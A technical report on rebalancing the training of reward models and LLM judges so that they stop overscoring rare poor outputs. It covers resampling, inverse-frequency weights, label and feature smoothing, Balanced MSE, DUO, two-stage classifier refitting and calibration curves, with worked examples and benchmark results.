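### Finding the cause

To check whether the scoring head has absorbed the score distribution, a developer can first test how well the model ranks outputs. If it ranks them well but scores poor outputs too high, that suggests the scoring head is the cause. In the worked example, a random poor output scores below a random good one 92 percent of the time, but the typical poor output scores more than two points too high.

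Retraining the head on a different mix gives a more precise test. With frozen features and cross-entropy loss, raising the share of poor outputs from 5 to 20 percent should lower the log odds of a 4 by log 19 − log 4, or 1.56, for every output. If they fall by about that much, the score distribution has the expected effect.

Poor ranking is harder to interpret because the scoring head may not be using useful features. The developer can test this by freezing the backbone and fitting a new head on equal numbers of good and poor outputs. If the new head ranks unseen outputs much better than the original did, the features already contained the evidence. If it does no better, the features probably lack the evidence or contain it in a form that a single linear layer cannot use. The test needs unseen outputs because, with thousands of features and 50 poor outputs, a linear layer can separate its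 training examples perfectly by chance.

The developer could also check the features by comparing pairs of nearly identical answers, for example by changing "two" to "three" in the strawberry reply and measuring how far the features move. Rewording the reply without changing its answer gives a baseline. If correcting the count moves the features no further than rewording does, the backbone probably doesn't represent the error.

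Grouping outputs by a noisy rating makes even a perfect grader appear to shrink scores, because the lowest group includes outputs that the rater marked too harshly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, avoids this by grouping essays by one person's score and measuring the judge's error against a second person's score, since the second person's mistakes are unrelated to the grouping. Comparing the two people in the same way shows whether the method itself creates a false pattern.

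The precaution changed the findings considerably. On 977 Portuguese essays with only one human score each, 12 prompted judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli treats those figures as upper limits. On four sets of English essays with two human scores, all 11 available judges compressed the scale on two sets. This pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

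The slope of one set of scores on another is a simpler measure. A slope of 0.5 means that when the human score drops by one point, the judge's score drops by half a point on average. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated slopes for ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, using 258 essays that two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. The slope of one rater's scores on the other's was 0.50, while the slopes for the automated judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These judges included the three LLMs and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

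Human disagreement alone can therefore produce a slope well below 1. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the comparison also favors the judges, because they regressed the judges' scores on the rounded average of two ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 between single ratings implies a slope of about 0.67 for an unbiased judge against that average, ignoring the rounding. The judges' slopes are well below 0.67, so noise explains part of their compression but probably not all of it.

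These slopes are still weak evidence about whether judges overscore poor outputs. Only one of the 1,548 ELLIPSE labels was a 1, and the judges scored the essays too low on average. In its main configuration, Jev scored the weakest group of essays about one level too low and the strongest group 1.6 levels too low. The judges also received only a rubric, with no reported training on ELLIPSE ratings. Their compression may have another cause, since *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM evaluators avoided both ends of the scale.

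Noise in human ratings should produce errors in both directions, mostly on outputs that raters disagreed about. But on ELLIPSE, 99.5 percent of Jev's errors were scores below the human label. In a set of answers to everyday questions, Jev matched the human rating for factual accuracy on 46 percent of the answers that raters disagreed about, but on only 17 percent of the 23 answers where they were unanimous. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that noise cannot explain these errors and suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

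## How can training be rebalanced towards rare scores?

Rebalancing makes rare scores count for more during a grader's training. The oldest methods show the grader rare examples more often or penalise errors on them more heavily. Two newer methods, label distribution smoothing and Balanced MSE, come from research on estimating people's ages from photographs, where most pictures show adults and few show infants or ninety-year-olds. Quality scores are like ages in that nearby values mean similar things, so the same formulas work for graders.

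### Resampling and weighting

Suppose that a team has 1,000 answers with human scores from 0 to 4, and only 20 of them have a 0. Ordinary training draws answers at random, so 2 percent of the draws are 0s. Resampling picks a score first and then an answer with that score. If n_y answers have the score y, the probability of picking y is

p(y) = n_y^q / Σ_k n_k^q

Setting q = 1 gives ordinary sampling. Setting q = 0 gives every score the same probability, which *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) calls class-balanced sampling. Square-root sampling, with q = ½, is a compromise between the two.

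Weighting keeps the ordinary draws and multiplies each squared error by a weight:

L = (1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)(sᵢ − yᵢ)², where w(y) = N / (K n_y)

N is the number of answers and K is the number of possible scores, so the average weight is 1. The same weights can multiply the cross-entropy loss of an LLM judge.

| Human score | Answers | Chance per draw, ordinary | Chance per draw, balanced | Inverse-frequency weight | Square-root weight |
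|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2% | 20% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 150 | 15% | 20% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 300 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 450 | 45% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Balanced sampling draws each answer, on average, as many times in 1,000 draws as its inverse-frequency weight. Each of the 20 worst answers appears ten times on average. Each answer with a 4 appears 0.44 times on average, and about 64 percent of them do not appear at all.

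Resampling and weighting have the same effect on average, but the effect of weighting varies more from batch to batch. With ordinary sampling and batches of 32 answers, 52 percent of batches contain no 0s. When a batch contains one 0, that answer's weight of 10 makes up more than a quarter of the batch's total. Balanced sampling puts about six 0s in every batch, which makes training steadier.

If the team used both balanced batches and the inverse-frequency weights, it would overcorrect, and the 0s would receive 67 percent of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues advise against combining such methods, because once one method has corrected the imbalance, a second adds nothing and can do harm. They also warn that discarding common examples can remove useful ones.

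### Why repetition invites memorising

In three passes of 1,000 balanced draws, the grader is trained on each of the 20 worst answers about 30 times. A backbone with billions of parameters can reduce its loss by learning to recognise those answers, perhaps from an odd phrase or the topic of the prompt, without learning what is wrong with them. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of overfitting the main risk of duplicating rare examples. Weighting carries the same risk, since an answer with a weight of 10 has as much influence as ten copies. The warning sign is an error close to zero on training answers scored 0 and a large error on new answers scored 0.

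Repetition also magnifies rating mistakes. If two of the 20 answers were scored too low, together they count as much in training as 45 answers with a score of 4.

Uneven weights also make the training signal noisier. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the inverse-frequency weights it is 335, so an average over the 1,000 weighted answers is about as noisy as an average over 335 equally weighted ones. Square-root weights correct less of the imbalance but give an effective sample size of 824.

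### Label and feature smoothing

Inverse-frequency weights become extreme when a score is almost empty. In a set of 1,000 answers, a score with a single example would get a weight of 200. Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, proposed label distribution smoothing (LDS), which treats a score as less rare if its neighbours are common. It replaces each count with a weighted average of the counts around it:

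ñ_y = Σ_k κ(y, k) n_k

The kernel κ is largest when k equals y and shrinks as the distance between them grows. Each example's weight is proportional to 1/ñ_y.

A simple kernel, for example, gives half its weight to the score itself and a quarter to each neighbour, or two thirds and one third at the ends of the scale. The smoothed count for a 0 is then ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 80 = 40, and for a 4 it is 400. If the average weight is kept at 1, the weight of a 0 falls from 10 to 5.6, while that of a 4 rises from 0.44 to 0.56. Smoothing reduces extreme weights but doesn't always prevent them. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) points out that weights still approach infinity where the smoothed density is very small, and that Yang and colleagues had to clip the density separately for each dataset.

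The case for smoothing rests on an experiment with two image collections, one of objects in 100 categories and one of faces aged 0 to 99. Yang and colleagues cut both down to the same skewed counts per category or age and trained the same type of network on each. For objects, categories with fewer examples had larger errors, with a correlation of −0.76 between count and error. For faces, the correlation was only −0.47, but it strengthened to −0.83 when the researchers used counts smoothed across neighbouring ages. The network therefore makes smaller errors on a rare age when the training set has plenty of people a few years older or younger.

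Adjacent quality scores may have less in common than adjacent ages. An 80-year-old looks much like an 81-year-old, but an answer that ignores the question, scored 0, may have little in common with one that addresses it badly, scored 1. If so, the grader learns little about 0s from the 80 answers scored 1, and LDS gives the 0s too little weight. A developer could check this by training a grader without any 0s and testing whether it still scores those answers near the bottom of the scale.

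Feature distribution smoothing (FDS), from the same paper, applies the idea to the features. In a network trained in the usual way, Yang and colleagues found that the features of one-year-olds resembled those of 30-year-olds more closely than the features of 17-year-olds did. They attribute this to the shortage of young children in the training data. FDS computes the mean μ_y and covariance Σ_y of the features for each age or score, averages both with the neighbouring values to get μ̃_y and Σ̃_y, and adjusts each training example:

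h̃ = Σ̃_y^½ Σ_y^−½ (h − μ_y) + μ̃_y

This replaces the average and spread of the features at that score with the smoothed versions. The adjustment applies only during training.

LDS changes only how much each example counts, whereas FDS changes the features, so in principle it could help a grader whose features do not separate good outputs from poor ones. FDS would need some adaptation for an LLM grader, because twenty answers are too few to estimate the full covariance of several thousand features, which means Σ_y^−½ does not exist. Smoothing the variance of each feature separately would avoid this problem.

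### Balanced MSE

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, changed the loss itself. In their method, the model's output s is the centre of a bell curve of width σ, which describes the likely human scores if every score were equally common. During training, the loss converts this curve into what the skewed data should look like, using the share π_k of each score k, and compares the result with the actual rating y:

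L = (s − y)² / 2σ² + log Σ_k π_k exp(−(s − k)² / 2σ²)

The first term is ordinary squared error, apart from the scaling. The second term is larger when s is close to common scores, so it pushes predictions away from them. After training, the developer uses s directly.

While plain squared error leads to the average rating of outputs with the same features, Balanced MSE is lowest when that average equals m(s), the mean rating that the skewed data should show for an output whose balanced score is s:

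m(s) = Σ_k k π_k exp(−(s − k)²/2σ²) / Σ_k π_k exp(−(s − k)²/2σ²)

With the counts in the table and σ = 1, m(0) is 1.08. If outputs have ratings that average 1.08, a grader trained with plain squared error scores them 1.08, and one trained with Balanced MSE scores them 0. Part of this difference comes from the ends of the scale rather than from rarity. Even with equal numbers of every score, a grader trained with Balanced MSE would give 0 to outputs whose ratings average 0.52.

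The scores from Balanced MSE depend considerably on the choice of σ. In the earlier worked example, the typical poor output scored 3.16 after ordinary training and 1.36 after training on balanced data. Training with Balanced MSE on the unbalanced data would give it a score of 2.5 − 2σ²/3, which is 1.83 with σ = 1 and 1.00 with σ = 1.5. Balanced MSE removes the preference for the common score, but σ determines how widely the scores spread, and a large value can push them off the scale.

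Ren and colleagues usually let the model learn σ along with its other parameters, but they also tried fixed values on IMDB-WIKI-DIR, a large set of face photographs, refitting only the network's last layer. Raising σ from 6 to 8 years reduced the error on rare ages from 29.79 to 27.83 years and increased it on common ages from 7.27 to 7.80, with every age in a group counting equally. Learning σ would fail in the worked example because the data contain only two scores, so stretching the predictions can compensate for any value of σ.

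For a grader with five possible scores, the developer can calculate π_k from the counts. Another version of the loss needs no counts because it uses the ratings in the current batch as a sample of the training distribution. This is convenient for targets with many dimensions but poorly suited to rare scores, since half the batches in the example contain no 0s.

An LLM judge trained with cross-entropy can use the equivalent correction, logit adjustment. The developer adds log π_k to the judge's raw output for the digit k during training, but not when the judge is in use. The added term supplies the preference for common scores, so the judge doesn't need to learn it.

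Inverse-frequency weights and Balanced MSE lead to the same scores when data is unlimited and the bell curve fits. Ren and colleagues argue that weighting does worse in practice because it amplifies the noise in the few rare labels. They fitted straight lines to 1,024 artificial data points with a bell-shaped distribution of labels. In the most skewed case, the mean squared error on balanced test data was 5.52 with ordinary training, 1.40 with inverse-frequency weights and 0.09 with Balanced MSE. However, Balanced MSE had an advantage in this test because the researchers generated the data with the same kind of noise that its formula assumes.

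### Rebalancing preference pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss uses no ratings, so it gives a developer no score counts to correct for. The developer can still give each pair a weight v:

L = −v log σ(s_c − s_r)

Here σ is the logistic function, not a noise width. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 80 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Multiplying the loss by v does not change this gap if v is the same whichever answer wins. If the developer used v = 10 only when A wins, the best gap would grow to log 40, or 3.69, which greatly exaggerates the preference. Giving extra weight to pairs that include a poor output, whichever answer wins, can help a reward model learn those comparisons more accurately, but it does not lower the ideal score of a poor output as weighting by rating does. It also leaves the arbitrary constant for each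 prompt unchanged.

Changing which pairs the reward model trains on is likely to matter more than changing their weights. The loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart with a strength of 1 − σ(s_c − s_r), where s_c is the score of the better answer and s_r is the score of the worse one. This strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when the better answer is 4 points ahead. A pair with one terrible answer and one excellent answer soon reaches that gap and then has almost no effect on training. Such pairs also cannot teach the reward model that a terrible answer is worse than a mediocre one.

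Comparisons between two low-scoring answers are scarce. If the 1,000 answers in the table were paired at random, 1.8 percent of the pairs would match a 0 with a 4, but only 0.32 percent would match a 0 with a 1, and 0.04 percent would contain two 0s. Rebalancing preference data therefore means choosing pairs by the quality of both answers, which requires ratings or some other check as well as preferences. Some datasets, including *HelpSteer2-Preference*, have already dropped the worst pairs.

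Comparing each poor answer with several others on the same prompt produces more pairs but no new examples of failure, so the risk of memorising stays the same.

### Results on ages and sentences

The most common test of these methods is AgeDB-DIR, which Yang and colleagues built from 12,208 training photographs. Some ages have a single photograph and the most common has 353. The benchmark calls an age rare if it has fewer than 20 training photographs and common if it has more than 100. Rare ages cover 23 percent of the age range but only 1.1 percent of the photographs, or about 134 pictures. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Representation for Imbalanced Regression through Geometric Constraints*, compared several methods on it, with these mean absolute errors in years:

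| Method | Rare ages | Ages in between | Common ages | All test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 12.61 | 9.30 | 6.66 | 7.67 |
| LDS and FDS together | 10.52 | 8.46 | 7.03 | 7.55 |
| Balanced MSE | 9.93 | 8.65 | 7.58 | 7.98 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 9.81 | 8.28 | 6.64 | 7.22 |

Balanced MSE reduced the error on rare ages by 2.68 years, about a fifth, but raised it by 0.92 years on common ages and 0.31 years overall. The overall error rose because common ages make up most of the test set, even though it is meant to be balanced. The errors for plain training imply a share of at least 60 percent. If the test set had the same mix of ages as the training set, the improvement on rare ages would lower the average error by only 0.03 years.

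Dong and colleagues' own method adds terms to the loss that spread the features of different ages evenly across the available space. It reduced the error on rare ages slightly more, without increasing the error on common ones. This is some evidence that better features can avoid the trade-off, though it comes from the method's designers.

It is less clear whether label smoothing (LDS) or feature smoothing (FDS) helps more. Yang and colleagues added each to square-root weights, which alone gave an error of 11.20 years on rare ages. Adding LDS reduced the error to 10.89 and adding FDS reduced it to 9.98, but adding both gave 10.79. When Zhou and colleagues reran the methods in 2026, LDS did better than FDS, with an error of 11.49 compared with 12.14. The error of plain training on rare ages ranged from 12.61 to 13.67 years across the three papers, so a difference of less than a year between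 methods is weak evidence that one is better.

STS-B-DIR, a text benchmark from Yang and colleagues, is closer to grading. A model rates how similar two sentences are from 0 to 5, after training on 5,249 sentence pairs. Plain inverse-frequency weights raised the mean squared error on rare scores from 0.984 to 1.046, but adding LDS to them lowered it to 0.955. In Dong and colleagues' runs, Balanced MSE reduced the error on both rare scores (from 1.075 to 0.809) and common ones (from 0.963 to 0.894). The network was a small, older design built on fixed word vectors, so these results are weak evidence about LLM graders.

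Rebalancing can also increase the error on rare values. Dong and colleagues tried the methods on four small tables of measurements, and both Balanced MSE and the combination of LDS and FDS had this effect on two of them. In the worst case, a dataset on abalone, the error on rare values rose from 7.97 to 9.37 with Balanced MSE and to 9.26 with LDS and FDS.

### Are rare examples also noisier?

Squared error treats every rating as equally reliable. Zhou and colleagues object that a model estimating age can be as unsure about a sharp photograph of an 80-year-old, a rare age, as about a blurred photograph of a 35-year-old.

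A common way to handle unequal noise is to have the model predict its own uncertainty σ̂ for each example, along with a score μ̂:

L = ½ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)² / 2σ̂²

Zhou and colleagues show why this can fail on rare examples. The model can reduce the loss on a badly wrong prediction by raising σ̂ until it matches the size of the error. This shrinks the gradient that corrects the score, which has size |y − μ̂|/σ̂², so larger errors end up with weaker corrections. When σ̂ matches the error, an answer that deserves a 0 but gets a 3 has a gradient of 3/9, or about 0.33, while an answer with an error of only 0.5 has a gradient of 0.5/0.25, or 2.

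Their method, DUO, reverses this by using uncertainty to strengthen the correction:

L_mean = (1 + w(y)σ̂) × ½(y − μ̂)²

A separate loss trains σ̂, and the formula above treats it as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower the loss from a large error by changing its uncertainty. With the inverse-frequency weights from the table, the error on the answer that deserves a 0 is multiplied by 31, compared with about 1.2 for an answer with a score of 4 and an error of 0.5. DUO also trains the features, pulling together those of examples whose likely scores overlap and pushing others apart. Rare examples usually have larger uncertainty, so their likely scores overlap with those of more neighbours.

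On AgeDB-DIR, DUO had an average error of 9.92 years on rare ages over five runs, compared with 13.38 for plain training and 9.69 for Balanced MSE. Without the feature training, its error was 10.79. The error on common ages rose only slightly, from 6.74 to 6.98. Zhou and colleagues also report that DUO had the lowest geometric mean error on rare ages, at 6.59. That comparison is unreliable because they report a geometric mean of 10.48 for Balanced MSE, which cannot be higher than its ordinary mean of 9.69. Dong and colleagues measured a geometric mean of 6.30 for Balanced MSE.

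The results were quite different on protein variants, where Balanced MSE reduced the error on rare values only from 7.37 to 7.28, while LDS reduced it to 4.36 and DUO to 4.11.

DUO's weakness in training graders is that σ̂ reflects the size of an error, whatever its cause. If a rater mistakenly gives a good answer a 0, the error will be large, and DUO will give that mistake even more weight than it already gets for having a rare score. This could matter because the human markers in Habibullah and colleagues' exam study disagreed most about the weakest students. Having several people rate every answer near the bottom of the scale would reduce the danger, and with only 20 such answers in 1,000, it would take little extra work.

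## How does two-stage training separate feature learning from scoring?

Two-stage training learns features from data in its natural proportions, then freezes the backbone and refits only the scoring head on rebalanced data. The idea comes from image classification. By 2019 researchers had many ways to rebalance training, but most trained the whole network at once, so it was hard to tell whether a gain on rare classes came from better features or from a last layer that predicted those classes more readily. To find out, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained the features and the last layer separately in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*.

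### The original recipe

Their main tests used ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. In the first stage, Kang and colleagues trained a network for 90 passes through the data with natural sampling and ordinary cross-entropy. They then froze the backbone, reset the classifier (the last layer, which has one weight vector per class) to random values and trained it for 10 passes with class-balanced sampling. Nam, Jang and Lee (2023), in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification with Stochastic Representations*, write the second stage as

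φ* = argmin_φ E[−log p(y | h(x); φ)], with each image of class y drawn with probability 1/(K n_y)

Here h(x) denotes the frozen features, φ the classifier's weights (the only part that changes), K the number of classes, and n_y the number of images in class y.

The table gives the percentage of test images that one network, ResNeXt-50, classified correctly. The test set has the same number of images in every class.

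| Training | Common classes (over 100 images) | In between | Rare classes (under 20 images) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, natural sampling | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network, class-balanced sampling | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Whole network, gradual change from natural to balanced | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
| Natural sampling, then refitted classifier | 61.8 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 |
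| Natural sampling, then weight normalisation | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 |

Refitting the classifier raised accuracy on rare classes from 7.7 to 27.4 percent without changing the backbone, so the features must already have contained much of the evidence that the original classifier did not use.

The classifiers in the second and fourth rows both learned from balanced samples and both got 61.8 percent on common classes, but the one with naturally trained features did far better on rare classes. Kang and colleagues also refitted classifiers on backbones trained with each type of sampling. Natural sampling gave the best results overall and on every group except the common classes, and they concluded that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. Natural sampling probably did better because balanced sampling makes less use of the variety in the training images. Balanced sampling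 shows each image from a class of 5 to the network 256 times as often as each image from a class of 1,280.

Kang and colleagues got higher overall accuracy when they froze the backbone in the second stage. Retraining only the classifier gave 49.5 percent, while retraining the whole network gave 46.3 percent, or 48.8 percent with a smaller learning rate. Adding layers to the classifier lowered accuracy on rare classes from 26.8 percent with one layer to 24.5 percent with two and 23.7 percent with three.

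On Places-LT, a dataset of scenes in 365 classes, refitting also raised accuracy on rare classes, from 8.2 to 24.9 percent. Nam and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-LT experiment and got 26.3 percent on rare classes after refitting, close to the original result.

### Weight normalisation

Kang and colleagues found a way to get nearly the same benefit without a second stage of training. In a classifier trained on natural data, common classes tend to have longer weight vectors. The classifier picks the class with the largest product w_j·h, so a long vector gives its class an advantage whatever the image shows. Normalisation shortens the long vectors:

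w̃_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ

With τ = 0 the vectors don't change, and with τ = 1 they all have the same length. Suppose a common class has a vector of length 2 and a rare class has one of length 1. An image's feature vector has length 1 and points more towards the rare class, with a cosine of 0.8 compared with 0.6 for the common class. With τ = 0, the classifier chooses the common class, because its product with the image's features is 1.2 and the rare class's is 0.8. With τ = 0.7, the value Kang and colleagues chose for ImageNet-LT, the common class's product drops to 0.74, so the classifier chooses the rare class.

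The value of τ determines how much accuracy shifts from common classes to rare ones, and the best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across datasets.

### A stronger version from 2026

Later methods made the first stage less biased towards common classes, so it was unclear whether refitting the classifier would still help. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* using Balanced Softmax, the logit adjustment described earlier for LLM judges, which adds log π_c to the output for class c during training only. They trained the whole network this way on natural data, then froze the backbone and continued training the classifier on balanced batches with the same loss. The classifier's weight vectors all have the same length, so refitting could change only their directions.

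Accuracy on rare classes rose in all eight combinations of dataset and degree of imbalance, by between 4.5 and 14.0 points on average over three runs. Overall accuracy rose in seven of the eight, usually by less than a point, and fell by 1.6 points on ImageNet-LT. The two largest datasets show why the overall results differ:

| Dataset and stage | Common classes | In between | Rare classes | All |
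|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, before refitting | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT, after refitting | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT, before refitting | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT, after refitting | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Common classes lost 9 points on ImageNet-LT and nearly 11 on Places-LT. On Places-LT the other classes gained enough to make up for it, and on ImageNet-LT they didn't. (These rare-class figures are not comparable with the 2019 ones. The overall figures match the plain average of the three groups, which suggests that each group holds about a third of the classes, so "rare" covers more of them here.)

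The method also looks better on the test sets than it would in practice, because the test sets weight every class equally. If 90 percent of images in practice came from common classes, 7 percent from medium-frequency ones and 3 percent from rare ones, the accuracy changes measured on Places-LT would amount to an overall drop of about 9 points. The same concern applies to a grader that scores mostly good outputs.

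Terven and colleagues attribute the gains to fairer training of the classifier's directions, since common classes still dominate the updates in the first stage. Another explanation is that the second stage corrects for rarity twice, through both the balanced batches and the log π_c term. With the 95 to 5 mix of 4s and 1s from the earlier example, a classifier that fitted this loss perfectly would choose a 1 unless the evidence for a 4 were more than 19 times as strong. This reversal of the original bias would fit the Places-LT result, where rare classes ended up with higher accuracy than common ones. Repeating the second stage without the log π_c term would help to separate the two explanations, but Terven and colleagues did not do this.

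An attempt to improve the refitted classifier further with artificial examples lowered its accuracy on rare classes from 25.1 to 20.7 percent on CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small images in 100 classes. The examples were feature vectors near the boundary between each class and its closest rival. The closest rival of a rare class is often a common class, so the added examples probably pulled the rare class's weights in the wrong direction.

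### From classes to scores

Yang and colleagues adapted the 2019 two-stage method to numeric targets. They trained a network normally, froze the backbone and refitted the final regression layer with inverse-frequency weights. The table shows the average error in predicted age, in years, on two face-photograph datasets. It compares this method with normal training and with applying square-root weights to the whole network.

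| Training | AgeDB-DIR, rare ages | AgeDB-DIR, common ages | AgeDB-DIR, all | IMDB-WIKI-DIR, rare ages | IMDB-WIKI-DIR, common ages | IMDB-WIKI-DIR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.67 | 6.62 | 7.77 | 26.33 | 7.23 | 8.06 |
| Refitted last stage | 11.99 | 6.98 | 7.74 | 25.13 | 7.07 | 7.81 |
| Whole network weighted | 11.20 | 7.16 | 7.81 | 22.76 | 7.24 | 7.87 |

Refitting helped on rare ages, but less than weighting the whole network did. On IMDB-WIKI-DIR, its improvement was only a third as large. On ImageNet-LT, by contrast, refitting beat every kind of whole-network sampling on rare classes. The age comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different weights. But refitting used the stronger weights and still helped less, which suggests that the frozen features limited it.

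Yang and colleagues' finding that one-year-olds and 30-year-olds have similar features supports this, because a new final layer can do little to separate two ages with nearly the same features.

On STS-B-DIR, the sentence-similarity test, refitting barely changed the results. Mean squared error on rare scores fell from 0.984 to 0.978, and correlation with human scores across all pairs rose from 0.742 to 0.745. Refitting with smoothed weights (LDS) worked better, with an error of 0.945 and a correlation of 0.757, so the choice of weights mattered more here than the decision to refit.

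### What a new scoring head can change

A reward model's scoring head computes a score s = w·h + b from the features h. Refitting the head can change the direction of w, which determines how much each feature counts relative to the others. It can also change the length of w, which stretches or squeezes all the scores, and the offset b, which moves them all up or down.

The toy grader from the start of the report shows the difference. Its features record fluency, relevance and factual error, and the correct head has w = (0.5, 1, −3) and b = 2.5. The faulty head gives errors a weight of only −0.5. Suppose that a developer tries to repair it by stretching and shifting its scores, using the formula 6s − 20:

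| Reply | Features h | Correct score | Faulty head | Stretched and shifted | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong count | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate but strays from the question | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

Stretching the scores corrects them for the first two replies but makes the third reply's score worse. The faulty head ranks the off-topic reply below the incorrect one, and no positive stretch or shift can reverse that order. Changing the direction of the head's weights can, because it raises the weight on errors and leaves the weight on relevance unchanged.

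None of these changes helps if the features miss the fault. Two outputs with the same h get the same score whatever the values of w and b. If their features differ slightly, the gap between their scores can be at most

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

If the features of a sound answer and a wrong one are only 0.01 apart, the head needs a weight vector with a length of at least 300 to score them 3 points apart. A harmless rewording that moves the features by 0.01 in the same direction would then also change the score by 3 points.

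Weight normalisation works on a classifier because the relative lengths of its weight vectors affect which class it predicts. A reward model has only one weight vector, w, so dividing it by ‖w‖^τ multiplies w·h by the same positive number for every output and doesn't change the ranking. An LLM judge that writes its score does have a separate vector for each digit, but fine-tuning often doesn't change those vectors, in which case their lengths cannot reflect how common each score was in the ratings.

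### When a calibration curve does the same job

A calibration curve converts a grader's scores into corrected scores. The simplest version is a straight line, s′ = as + c, where a scales the score and c shifts it.

If a is positive, the correction doesn't change how the outputs are ranked. A linear correction can therefore do the same thing as a refitted head that changes only the scale and offset of the scores.

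Under simple conditions, rebalancing a linear head changes nothing else. Suppose that the average features of outputs with true score y are α + βy, and that the features vary around this average with the same covariance Σ at every score. If v is the variance of the ratings after weighting, least squares gives

w = [v / (1 + vq)] Σ⁻¹β, where q = βᵀΣ⁻¹β

The weighting affects v, which appears only in the fraction at the front, so rebalancing changes the length of w but not its direction, Σ⁻¹β.

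HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which have a mean of 2.87 and a variance of 1.61, illustrate the size of the effect. A reward model that meets these conditions and explains half of the variation in the ratings gives answers rated 0 an average score of 1.44 and answers rated 4 an average of 3.44. Refitting its head with equal weight on all five ratings lowers those averages to 0.89 and 3.11. Replacing each old score s with 1.11s − 0.70 gives exactly the same result.

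A steeper line, 2s − 2.87, would remove the average error at every rating. But it would raise the mean squared error on the natural mix from 0.81 to 1.61, the same error the developer would get by giving every answer a 2.87. The error rises because the line magnifies the grader's random errors along with the useful differences between its scores.

With only 20 poor answers, a line is more practical to fit than a scoring head because it has two parameters to estimate rather than thousands. But the developer also needs to rebalance the calibration data, because a line fitted by ordinary least squares to ratings in their natural proportions would reproduce the shrinkage.

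Refitting can do more than a calibration curve when the conditions fail. For example, answers rated 1 to 3 might contain factual errors that get more serious as the rating falls, while answers rated 0 ignore the question altogether. The features of the 0s then won't lie on the same straight line as the rest, and extra weight on the 0s will turn w towards the features that mark an ignored question. A developer can check for this by comparing how well the old and new heads rank unseen outputs. If they rank them equally well, a calibration curve would probably have been enough.

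### Changing the features instead

Dong and colleagues' method works on the features directly. It scales every feature vector to length 1, placing it on the surface of a sphere, and averages the vectors for each age. These averages trace a path across the sphere as age increases. In a plainly trained network, rare ages occupy only a small part of the surface, which makes them harder to tell apart.

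One added loss rewards the path for passing close to as much of the surface as possible. Another keeps the path smooth and evenly spaced by penalising large steps between neighbouring averages c_k and c_{k+1}:

L = Σ_k ‖c_{k+1} − c_k‖² / (y_{k+1} − y_k)

The two losses must be used together, because the second alone could shrink the whole path to a point. A third loss pulls each photograph's features towards the average for its age and away from the averages for other ages. A single batch rarely contains every age, so for the missing ages the method uses averages stored from the previous pass through the data.

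On AgeDB-DIR, the share of the surface belonging to rare ages rose from 1.98 to 15.80 percent. The error on those ages fell from 12.61 to 9.81 years, and the overall error fell from 7.67 to 7.22. Yang and colleagues' refitted layer lowered the overall error by only 0.03 years and increased the error on common ages. Because the two experiments had different plain baselines, the proportional changes on rare ages are a fairer comparison. The new features reduced the error on those ages by 22 percent, and the refitted layer reduced it by 12 percent.

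Giving rare ages more space does not fully explain the lower error. LDS and FDS together gave rare ages only 4.95 percent of the surface, yet reached an error of 10.52 years. Dong and colleagues got an error of 11.92 years with only the two path losses and 12.71 with only the third loss, which was slightly worse than plain training. They saw the large improvement only with all three losses.

For sentence similarity, Dong and colleagues report rank correlations, which no increasing calibration curve can change. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.740 to 0.769 across all sentence pairs and from 0.843 to 0.879 among pairs with rare scores, so the new features improved the ordering. The mean squared error on rare scores also fell, from 1.075 to 0.745.

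These results weaken the case for applying the 2019 conclusion about features to scores. Naturally trained features were good enough for rare classes in ImageNet-LT, but on faces, changing the features helped more than training a new final layer. Dong and colleagues trained the whole network together and did not refit the last layer afterwards, so their experiment does not show whether combining the two approaches would add their gains.

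Nam and colleagues averaged the weights of an image model's backbone over the later part of training. At first, accuracy on the medium-frequency classes of ImageNet-LT stayed at about 40.8 percent, and accuracy on rare classes fell. After they refitted the classifiers, the averaged backbone was ahead by 0.8 points on the medium-frequency classes and 0.5 points on the rare ones. A developer who tests new features with the old scoring head may therefore reject a better backbone.

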